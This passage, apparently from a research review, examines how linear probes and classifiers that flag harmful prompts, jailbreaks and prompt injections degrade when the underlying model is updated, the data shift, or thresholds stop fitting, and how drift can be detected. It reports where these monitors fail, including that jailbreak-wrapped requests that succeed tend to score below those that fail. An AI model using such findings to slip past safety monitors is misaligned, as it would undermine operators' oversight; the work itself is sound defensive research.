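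Some of the confidence numbers are also inconsistent. If 38.4% of all test comments were high-confidence errors, as the paper reports, and 48.3% were errors of any kind, then about 80% of errors had high confidence, not 72%. ECE rises from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure, but the text gives a starting value of 1.2%. The figure's starting value is more plausible. If the two classes' scores form bell curves of equal height and width, an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 77% to 82%. Average confidence was 85%, which is 3 to 8 points higher, and ECE cannot be smaller than this gap.

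Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. With the base model, 12.3% of comments were closer to the mean of the wrong class, compared with 18.7% with the instruction-tuned model. But the instruction-tuned model also has nearly seven times as many parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. They also report that AUROC fell by 41.2% for the instruction-tuned model and 39.2% for the base model. If both classifiers ended at 0.50, the instruction-tuned one would have fallen further only because it started at 0.85 rather than 0.82.

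The main text describes the simulated changes as realistic and argues that they probably understate the danger. The appendix gives a more cautious account, in which real updates may change embeddings differently and the size of changes in production is an open question.

### Probes on real successor models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos used successors that developers had released. He trained activation probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. DeepSeek had made one, a distilled model, by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. The other was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's own developer. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) had already found that probes often transfer from base to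 instruction-tuned models, for example when they predict a model's answers about many attributes of occupations, but it did not cover distilled models.

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Its safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process, and its unsafe prompts use the same words in harmful requests. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens at one layer and fitted logistic regression to the averages. He tested each probe on kinds of prompts left out of its training. He also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the mean of the safe prompts to the mean of the unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor.

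| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The results don't rule out small losses. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. He also tested only one distillation method and two families of base models, and he gave the chat models plain text instead of their usual chat format.

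On XSTest, a new probe trained on a successor always scored higher than the original probe did on the base model. For the instruction-tuned models, the gain was between 0.016 and 0.052. These results show no sign that instruction tuning makes the classes harder to separate. The comparison is also cleaner than the one by Sahoo and colleagues because each successor is the same size as its base model.

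Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. He took 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. He also added 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The AUROC figures below measure how well the probes separate the toxic prompts from the benign ones that sound harmful. The shares of prompts flagged are for the base models.

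| | Qwen Math 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the base model | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Change on the distilled model | −0.010 | +0.042 | +0.011 | −0.015 |
| Change on the instruction-tuned model | +0.016 | +0.024 | +0.053 | +0.011 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Benign prompts that sound harmful flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
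| Ordinary instructions flagged | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Toxic prompts flagged at a threshold set on XSTest | 19% | 22% | 22% | 34% |

AUROC again changed little with the model, but it was much lower than on XSTest. In the last row, the threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts catches only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from OR-Bench. The model stayed the same, so this drop comes from changing the dataset.

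Changing the model also raised false alarms at the default threshold of 0. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the distilled models. Shire and Kim likewise found that AUROC stayed stable while false alarms rose when they replaced the models under their probes.

Some of the stability may come from the wording of the prompts, which doesn't change when the model does. A classifier that used only short sequences of characters reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, but its 0.640 on OR-Bench was only 0.03 below the probe on Llama. To the extent that a probe responds to alarming phrases, it can keep working if the new model represents those phrases similarly, even if that model doesn't preserve a subtler notion of harm.

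### How a probe can survive a rotation

A linear score depends only on an embedding's position along the weight vector. In an invented example with two coordinates, benign requests have their mean at (0, 0) and harmful requests at (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.983. An update then moves the mean of the harmful requests to (3, 1.73). This rotates the direction from the benign mean to the harmful mean by 30°, but each request's first coordinate is unchanged, so the scores, the false positive rate and the recall stay the same.

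A retrained classifier would do slightly better in this example, with an AUROC of 0.993, because the means are now 3.46 apart. The old classifier captures 87% of the separation in the new model's embeddings (3 ÷ 3.46, the cosine of 30°). It performs exactly as well as before, so the 87% does not indicate a loss in performance.

Tsatsos used this cosine as a benchmark. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds and rotation were the only reason the old probe lost separation, the probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models. The four probes kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the weights, where a probe cannot detect it. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families and did not appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models.

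AUROC would have fallen only moderately even without this advantage, because most of the class difference still lies along the old weights after a rotation of 35°. A new probe on the distilled Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of that probe's separation would give 0.886, and the old probe reached 0.897.

Random noise adds an unrelated number to each score, so a harmful request can end up below a benign one that it used to outrank, and moving the threshold or rescaling the scores cannot restore the order. But when a language model is updated, every text goes through the same new model, so texts with similar embeddings tend to move in similar ways, and many pairs of requests stay in order.

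Distilling a model can move embeddings about as far as adding noise to them. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the hidden states of individual prompts in the distilled and base models had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of 38° to 16°. The noise that Sahoo and colleagues added at σ = 0.02 turns embeddings by about 31°. The comparison is rough, because a few very large coordinates can dominate such cosines.

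Among the successor models, the rotation of the safety direction did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", mostly rotated by similar amounts under distillation. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use a better measure in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, where they compare two probes by a cosine weighted by the covariance of the new data. They build on an earlier finding that this measure predicts a probe's AUROC on new data with an *R*² of 0.98. However, it requires a second probe trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining why a probe still works than for avoiding the need to collect labels.

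### Updates that weaken a probe

Other experiments with real updates found larger losses. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts. He froze the probes, quantized or fine-tuned the models, and remeasured AUROC for 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

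Quantization had little effect. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the method, and none of the 840 combinations with quantized models fell below 0.70. Sahoo and colleagues used random noise partly to imitate quantization errors, so real quantization appears to be far milder than their simulation.

Fine-tuning was riskier. Duan used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the model's weights. Depending on the variant, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and about 14% fell below 0.70. Duan's totals imply that at least half of the probes for harmful prompts lost 0.05 or more after fine-tuning. Across all updates, including quantization, these probes had a median AUROC loss of 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

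The updated models still contained the information that the probes needed. Duan trained a new probe on the updated model in 42 combinations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He also repaired old probes by mapping the new hidden states to the old ones. Performance got worse when he used a random rotation as the map, so probes are not robust to rotations in general.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found clear losses on XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos found almost none. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 100) on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. The distilled models had gone through a far larger update, so the number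 of training examples doesn't predict the loss. The content of the examples may matter more, since refusal training directly changes how a model treats unsafe requests. But instruction tuning usually includes some refusal training too, and Tsatsos's probes still worked after it. Duan's losses on XSTest were also milder, reaching 0.05 or more in only 8% of combinations across all updates.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Bakker and Louizos averaged their results over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated the classes in the base model. The choice of layer probably matters little, because Tsatsos got similar results with one fixed layer per model family, and a simpler classifier based on the class means lost at most 0.030 AUROC at any layer. The test prompts may matter more, because those in Tsatsos's experiment were a different kind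 from the training prompts. His probes started with an AUROC of about 0.9, compared with a median of 0.99 in Duan's experiment. If a probe does well partly because it was trained on similar prompts, its performance may drop more when the model changes.

All these updates started from the weights of the old model, which probably kept much of its coordinate system in place. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, were trained independently, although both have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the probes performed at chance on trivia questions and in detecting unsafe responses. An operator who replaces a text encoder with an unrelated one should expect the same result, even if the vectors have the same length. A probe did transfer well once Bakker and Louizos described each text by its distances to a shared set of reference texts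 instead of by its coordinates, so the two models organised the texts in similar ways.

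## Tests on datasets the classifier has not seen

Requests can change even when the embedding model stays the same. Researchers usually simulate this change by training a classifier on some collections of prompts and testing it on others. In these tests, the best classifiers reach an AUROC of about 0.96, while the worst flag a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones.

### Why a random split flatters a classifier

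In the most common test, developers pool several datasets, train on a random 80% of the prompts and test on the rest, so both parts contain prompts from every dataset. Many public datasets contain only harmful or only benign prompts, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the dataset. For example, if every email in the pool is benign, a subject line is good evidence that a text is benign, and the classifier will tend to let a fraudulent email through.

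In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect on 105,034 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections, and ordinary instructions and emails. Fomin merged two datasets about extracting a password, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

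Based on the dataset sizes, a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.97, even though it could not recognise harm. The source dataset is also easy to identify. Fomin trained a logistic regression to do this from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was right 89% of the time.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Researchers train a classifier on every dataset except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset. With 17 datasets, they must train 17 classifiers, but a logistic regression classifier takes only minutes to train.

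### Linear probes on 17 left-out datasets

Fomin fitted logistic regression to the hidden state at the end of the user's message and compared the two kinds of test on four language models.

| Language model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

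The four models look equally good on random splits, but their AUROCs differ by up to 0.09 on left-out datasets. A dataset with a single class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. If one classifier's scores are all slightly higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each classifier ranks prompts well. Some of the loss between random splits and left-out datasets may therefore come from these offsets, which a new threshold could correct, rather than from poor ranking.

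Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison dataset by dataset. The table is for Llama-3.1-8B with the default threshold.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, 60% benign | 95.8% | 77.8% |
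| Enron | benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | injections, 63% benign | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but large ones matter in practice. The false positive rate on Enron emails was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none. At the same threshold, the rate on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, was only 0.4% even when Dolly was left out of the training data. An operator who measured false positives only on instructions like these would not see how much the rate could rise when users start pasting in emails.

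Recall varied just as much, even between datasets of the same kind. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Leaving out both at once lowered recall on the two together from about 70% to 45%. Having a similar dataset in the training data therefore raises recall a great deal, and recall on a harm topic unlike any in the training data will probably be lower than the leave-one-dataset-out figures.

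Llama Guard, a guard model, caught 97% of plain harmful requests with a false positive rate of 3.0%, compared with 70% and 6.8% for the probe. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 71% of them compared with 29% for Llama Guard.

The experiment also included a classifier based on Mahalanobis distance to the class means, which is similar to the prototype moderator by Chrabąszcz and colleagues but uses a single layer. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, against 81.8% for logistic regression. Its average was lower because of two datasets of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. On the other 15 datasets, it was about 3 points more accurate than logistic regression, which fits the earlier finding that LDA holds up slightly better than logistic regression on unfamiliar requests.

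### Which features are shortcuts

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few dozen are active at a time. Such features are often easier to interpret than the coordinates of the hidden state. Fomin fitted a linear classifier to them and refitted it with each dataset left out. For feature *j*, with weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ without dataset *i*, the retention is

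*r*ⱼ = minimum over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ *w*ⱼ

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A negative retention means that the weight changes sign. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts on Llama from 14% to 56%.

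Eight of the 14 shortcuts on Llama hardly distinguish malicious from benign prompts overall and mainly identify which dataset a prompt comes from. The other six are active much more often on malicious prompts, so they look like signs of an attack. But one of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap, which accounts for six of the shortcuts, supplies nearly all the examples of password extraction, so a feature that correctly detected attempts to extract a password would lose its weight without Mosscap. But every Mosscap prompt has the same system prompt, and a feature that detected only that text would lose its weight too, so retention cannot be used to distinguish the two.

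Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Removing the 16 hidden-state directions that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify harm, which makes it hard to remove information about the dataset without also removing information about harm.

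### Probes that learn form instead of meaning

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly learn how harmful prompts are phrased. They trained each probe, a linear classifier, on the last token's hidden state, using one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was about 99% or higher. The next table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged in datasets they were not trained on.

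| Language model | Harmful training set | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

A lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts, but the probes would still separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. Even in the first row, the bell-curve formula gives an AUROC of only about 0.65 on HarmBench and 0.73 on AdvBench.

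Wang and colleagues then ran several controls. In one, a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences reached 84% to 100% accuracy on prompts from the training datasets, and usually more than 95%. This shows that the ordinary test is easy, but not that the probes used the same cues.

In a more direct control, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes flagged 0% to 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest.

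The controls are convincing evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about hidden states in general. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench contain many commands. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could learn to separate questions from commands, because its training data contained no harmful commands. It would then classify harmful commands as benign. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts, so information about harmfulness was probably available somewhere in them.

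Small training sets can cause similar problems. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and data theft, using 10 harmful prompts and 10 benign prompts from Alpaca per probe. They tested the probes on new data, consisting of 100 school maths problems and 100 prompts from HarmBench, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it.

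| Source of the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the attention layers | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Main hidden state | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Since half the new prompts were harmful, guessing would give 0.50. The maths problems are an easy benign test because they look nothing like harmful requests. Most of the errors were harmful prompts that the probes missed. Results also differed greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. With the attention outputs, recall on HarmBench was high in the middle layers and lower in the early and late ones.

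The 55 probes were also nearly the same, since a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among their weights in all layers but one. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a common direction for harmfulness. But every probe used Alpaca as its benign class, so the direction could partly reflect other differences between Alpaca and the harmful dataset that are present whatever the topic.

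### High-stakes probes and a weaker repeat

McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes requests did much better on unfamiliar data, and the way they built their training set probably helped. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the high-stakes and low-stakes requests differed too obviously in vocabulary. They instead had it generate pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, and then write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used a word-counting classifier to find and remove prompts whose class was obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial", which leaves a probe fewer shortcuts to learn.

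The test data came from six other sources, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and dialogues in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled them by the same procedure as the training data, rating the stakes from 1 to 10, so the definition of "high-stakes" stayed the same between training and testing. McKenzie and colleagues discarded prompts with ratings from 4 to 7 and those with uncertain labels, which left few borderline cases in the test. Real traffic has many borderline cases, so the AUROC would probably be lower there.

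In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused part of this training data and one of the test sets, 2,984 conversations from Anthropic-HH. They compared five linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B instead of the 70B model. The probes' AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data but fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on Anthropic-HH, to between 0.686 and 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 on the same conversations.

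Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the smaller model is the most plausible reason. But they cite a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. If that comparison applies to Anthropic-HH, model size explains about 0.03 of the roughly 0.2 difference.

### What explains the disagreement

Other results suggest that model size matters little above about 8 billion parameters. Fomin obtained an AUROC of 0.910 on left-out datasets with a 70B Llama model, almost the same as with the 8B model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 70B model did worse on both harmful datasets. The two small Qwen models in Fomin's comparison did worse than the others, but they also come from a different model family.

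Training data explains more. Wang and colleagues took each class from a single source, so a text's source determined its label. Fomin used 16 or 17 sources at a time and got much better results on new ones, and McKenzie and colleagues deliberately matched the two classes. But matching does not solve the problem completely. Tsatsos trained his successor-model probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, but the probes still ranked prompts from OR-Bench much less well. Bajwa and Poesio started from McKenzie and colleagues' matched data and still lost 0.20 or more.

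The choice of which token a probe reads can change results more than the choice of model. On a dataset of emails with hidden instructions, Fomin's probe caught 71% of attacks when it read the last token of the user's message, but 29% when it read the final token of the prompt, four tokens later. On HarmBench, the probe did better with the final token, catching 65% of attacks against 43% with the earlier one. The tokens in between are markers that the chat format adds, and they are the same for every prompt.

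On high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression scored 0.774 when it averaged over all tokens and less than 0.69 when it used only the last one. They also excluded the chat-format markers, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training prompt, because they expected the markers to dilute the signal. McKenzie and colleagues had kept them. A marker after the message can carry information about the whole message, so excluding the markers may have reduced accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples, a different layer and a compressed version of the model. They did not vary these choices one at a time on this test, so the cause of most of the drop remains unknown.

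The 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark also differ in their labels, because they come from different teams that counted different things as malicious, from requests for weapons to attempts to extract a password. The drop in AUROC on a left-out dataset therefore reflects both covariate shift and concept shift. McKenzie and colleagues kept the definition fixed, so their result isolates covariate shift more cleanly but reflects less fully what happens when an operator buys or borrows labelled data.

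### Calibration and thresholds on changed prompts

An operator also needs to know whether thresholds and probabilities carry over to new data. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from ranking in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, then paraphrased, translated or encoded the test prompts.

They applied every such change to both classes, because otherwise a score can separate the classes by detecting the change instead of the harm. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, in formats such as base64 that turn text into strings of letters and digits, their score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how varied the characters were, which could detect the encoding but not the harm, reached at least 0.997 on the same test. When they encoded both classes, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

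They insert three fixed vectors into the prompt and measure how strongly the language model attends to them in each of its 1,024 attention heads. Their main classifier uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to turn these measurements into a probability, so it is not linear and does not take an embedding as input. The table gives its results on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how much F1 changed when they moved only the threshold, using labelled prompts from the new data.

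| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | Slope | F1, old threshold | Change in F1 after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, unchanged | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.54 | 0.925 | +0.012 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 0.559 | +0.105 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.32 | 0.734 | +0.035 |
| English, after a round trip through translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.76 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.43 | 0.731 | −0.012 |
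| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.42 | 0.688 | +0.061 |

The classifier was already overconfident before the data changed, with a calibration slope of 0.54. On the encoded prompts, the slope was close to zero and ECE was between 0.68 and 0.75, because the score was no longer related to whether a prompt was harmful.

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do, but the table only partly supports this. F1 falls sharply with the old threshold, but refitting it recovers 0.105 on WildJailbreak, 0.061 on French and 0.035 on paraphrases, and slightly lowers F1 on Chinese. F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Flagging every prompt in the original test pool, where 78% are harmful, would give an F1 of 0.87. With the refitted threshold, F1 was only 0.72 on the Chinese translations and 0.75 on the French ones, so those sets probably contain a smaller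 share of harmful prompts, which makes comparisons of F1 between rows unreliable.

Much of the problem on WildJailbreak came from this prevalence shift. When Luo and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in both datasets, ECE on WildJailbreak fell from 0.366 to 0.149. The best threshold from the original data then gave an F1 of 0.790, close to the 0.796 from the best possible threshold. With the same weighting, the gap was larger for two other scores. One of these measures how far a hidden state lies along a direction associated with refusal, so it is closer to a linear probe than the XGBoost score is.

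Luo and colleagues also fitted a recalibration slope and intercept to unchanged BeaverTails prompts and applied the same correction everywhere.

| Test prompts | ECE before | ECE after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, unchanged | 0.045 | 0.009 | 1.02 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrases | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.63 |
| English, after a round trip | 0.041 | 0.171 | 1.49 |
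| Chinese translation | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.85 |
| French translation | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.82 |

The correction helped on most sets of changed prompts, though it left errors of 12 to 15 percentage points on three sets. On WildJailbreak, the slope is almost exactly 1 but the probabilities are still far off, so the remaining error is mainly in the intercept. On the round-trip English prompts, the correction made calibration four times worse. The classifier had been less overconfident on these prompts than on the original ones, so the correction was too strong.

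The most relevant test for an operator with a fixed false positive rate used the score that 1% of 500 benign prompts exceeded as the threshold. On new prompts of the same kind, the false positive rate was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, it was 0.2%, and the classifier caught 3% of harmful prompts. Benign scores were lower there, so the threshold was too high, and one that gave a 1% false positive rate on WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. The original threshold also depends on only about five high scores, so a different sample of benign prompts can move it noticeably.

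### Linear classifiers in the same experiment

Luo and colleagues also fitted two classifiers with flat boundaries, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, to the same attention measurements. On unchanged prompts, both matched XGBoost's AUROC of about 0.98. On changed prompts, the average AUROC was 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for the support vector machine, and 0.75 for XGBoost.

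Japanese translations account for part of this. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.228 on them, and the linear classifiers had only 0.01 to 0.08. An AUROC near zero means that the classifier ranks almost every benign prompt above almost every harmful one. The scores still separate the two classes, and reversing their sign would make the classifier nearly perfect. An operator would need labels to discover that the ranking is reversed.

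The translation software probably caused the reversal, according to the paper, because it produced Japanese prompts that resembled one another 2.4 times as much as the English originals did. The paper therefore doesn't treat the result as clean evidence that the classifier fails on Japanese. XGBoost's average of 0.75 matches its mean over the five changed datasets in the table and the Japanese one. Leaving out Japanese raises that average to 0.86. If the linear averages cover the same six datasets, they rise to about 0.65 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the support vector machine. The linear classifiers therefore did worse than XGBoost even without the faulty translations.

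In Fomin's experiment, by contrast, the linear probe beat a small neural network on left-out datasets. The two experiments used different inputs, and attention measurements may suit a linear classifier less well than hidden states do. Neither experiment shows that linear classifiers in general perform better or worse than nonlinear ones when the data change.

### Harmful intent and successful attacks

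A classifier can recognise harmful requests and still miss those most likely to get a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, both as written and wrapped in a jailbreak, such as a role-play or security-research framing. The jailbreaks raised the number of requests that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27, while the AUROC for telling harmful requests from benign ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

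Among the 100 wrapped requests, the successful ones tended to score lower than the failures. A random successful request scored above a random failure only 22% of the time. With a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, the classifier caught 31 of the 73 requests that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. The overall recall of 35% does not show this difference.

The result depends on the language model. On Mistral, which answered about 70% of the harmful requests with or without the wrapping, the scores were almost unrelated to whether an attack succeeded. Llama also had few successes, and another language model judged which answers were harmful. With a second judge, there were only 14 successes, but the figure was again 22%. Operators who measure recall on collections of jailbreaks should therefore check separately how many successful attacks get past the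 classifier.

### Datasets in place of dates

All of these experiments use a new dataset to represent a later month, rather than sorting requests by date. In actual traffic, most requests usually still resemble earlier ones, whereas a new dataset changes everything at once. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out results can underestimate or overestimate performance on actual traffic, depending on how well the datasets represent it.

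A mixture of datasets gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose an operator's benign requests resemble Dolly, where the probe's false positive rate was 0.4%, and 10% of them are then replaced by emails like Enron's, where the rate was 17.4%. The overall rate becomes 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 17.4% = 2.1%. This is far below the rate on emails alone, but it is about five times the original rate, and the emails account for over 80% of the false alarms.

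These experiments also use the internal states of language models that generate text, so they provide little evidence about separate text encoders. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) did include four encoders. Linear classifiers on their internal layers often reached an F1 above 0.90 for prompts about finance, law and regulation, and around 0.75 for social media. But Ermellino and colleagues trained a new classifier for every domain, with 500 examples each, and another for every language, with 200, because they expect "safe" and "unsafe" to mean different things in different settings. Their results show that 500 labelled examples can be enough for a familiar domain, but they do not measure how well a classifier trained on one domain, such as finance, works on another, such as social media.

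## Detecting drift without labels in simulated request streams

Tests on unseen datasets show how much a change in the data can worsen a classifier's performance, but an operator also has to notice when the data have changed. Requests arrive one at a time, and almost none have labels. A drift detector therefore compares recent requests with a reference sample from a period when the classifier was known to work, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers test detectors on simulated streams, where they know when the change begins.

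### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For every possible score *x*, it takes the share of recent requests that score at or below *x* and the same share in the reference sample. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*recent(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*)|

If 70% of reference requests but 50% of recent ones score below −3, *D* is at least 0.20. The true distance is also 0.20 when benign scores are Gaussian and rise by half a standard deviation.

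Two samples from the same distribution also differ a little by chance. With 100 recent scores and 500 reference scores, the distance *D* between such samples exceeds 0.15 in 5% of cases. So 100 requests are usually enough to detect a rise of half a standard deviation, but not a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives a distance of 0.04.

The test uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same result for log-odds and probabilities. It cannot detect a change that does not affect the scores, such as a new topic whose embeddings differ from the old ones only in directions perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector.

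### Comparing embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the embeddings themselves. It starts from a similarity between two embeddings, usually *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. It then combines three averages:

MMD² = average *k*(new, new) + average *k*(old, old) − 2 × average *k*(new, old)

If the old and new requests come from the same distribution, the averages in MMD² nearly cancel and its value is close to zero. If a programming assistant brings in hundreds of questions about processes and ports, these resemble one another more than they resemble the old requests, so MMD² rises. To see how large MMD² gets by chance, the operator can randomly split the reference embeddings into two groups, calculate MMD² between them, and repeat this a thousand times.

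Another way to detect drift is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If it does better than chance on requests it was not trained on, the data have changed. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*. They plotted the first two principal components of the embeddings for two collections of tweets, one gathered by emoticon and one by subject. The collections were visibly separate in the plots for five of the six language models, although Vargas and colleagues call their method qualitative and offer no test statistic.

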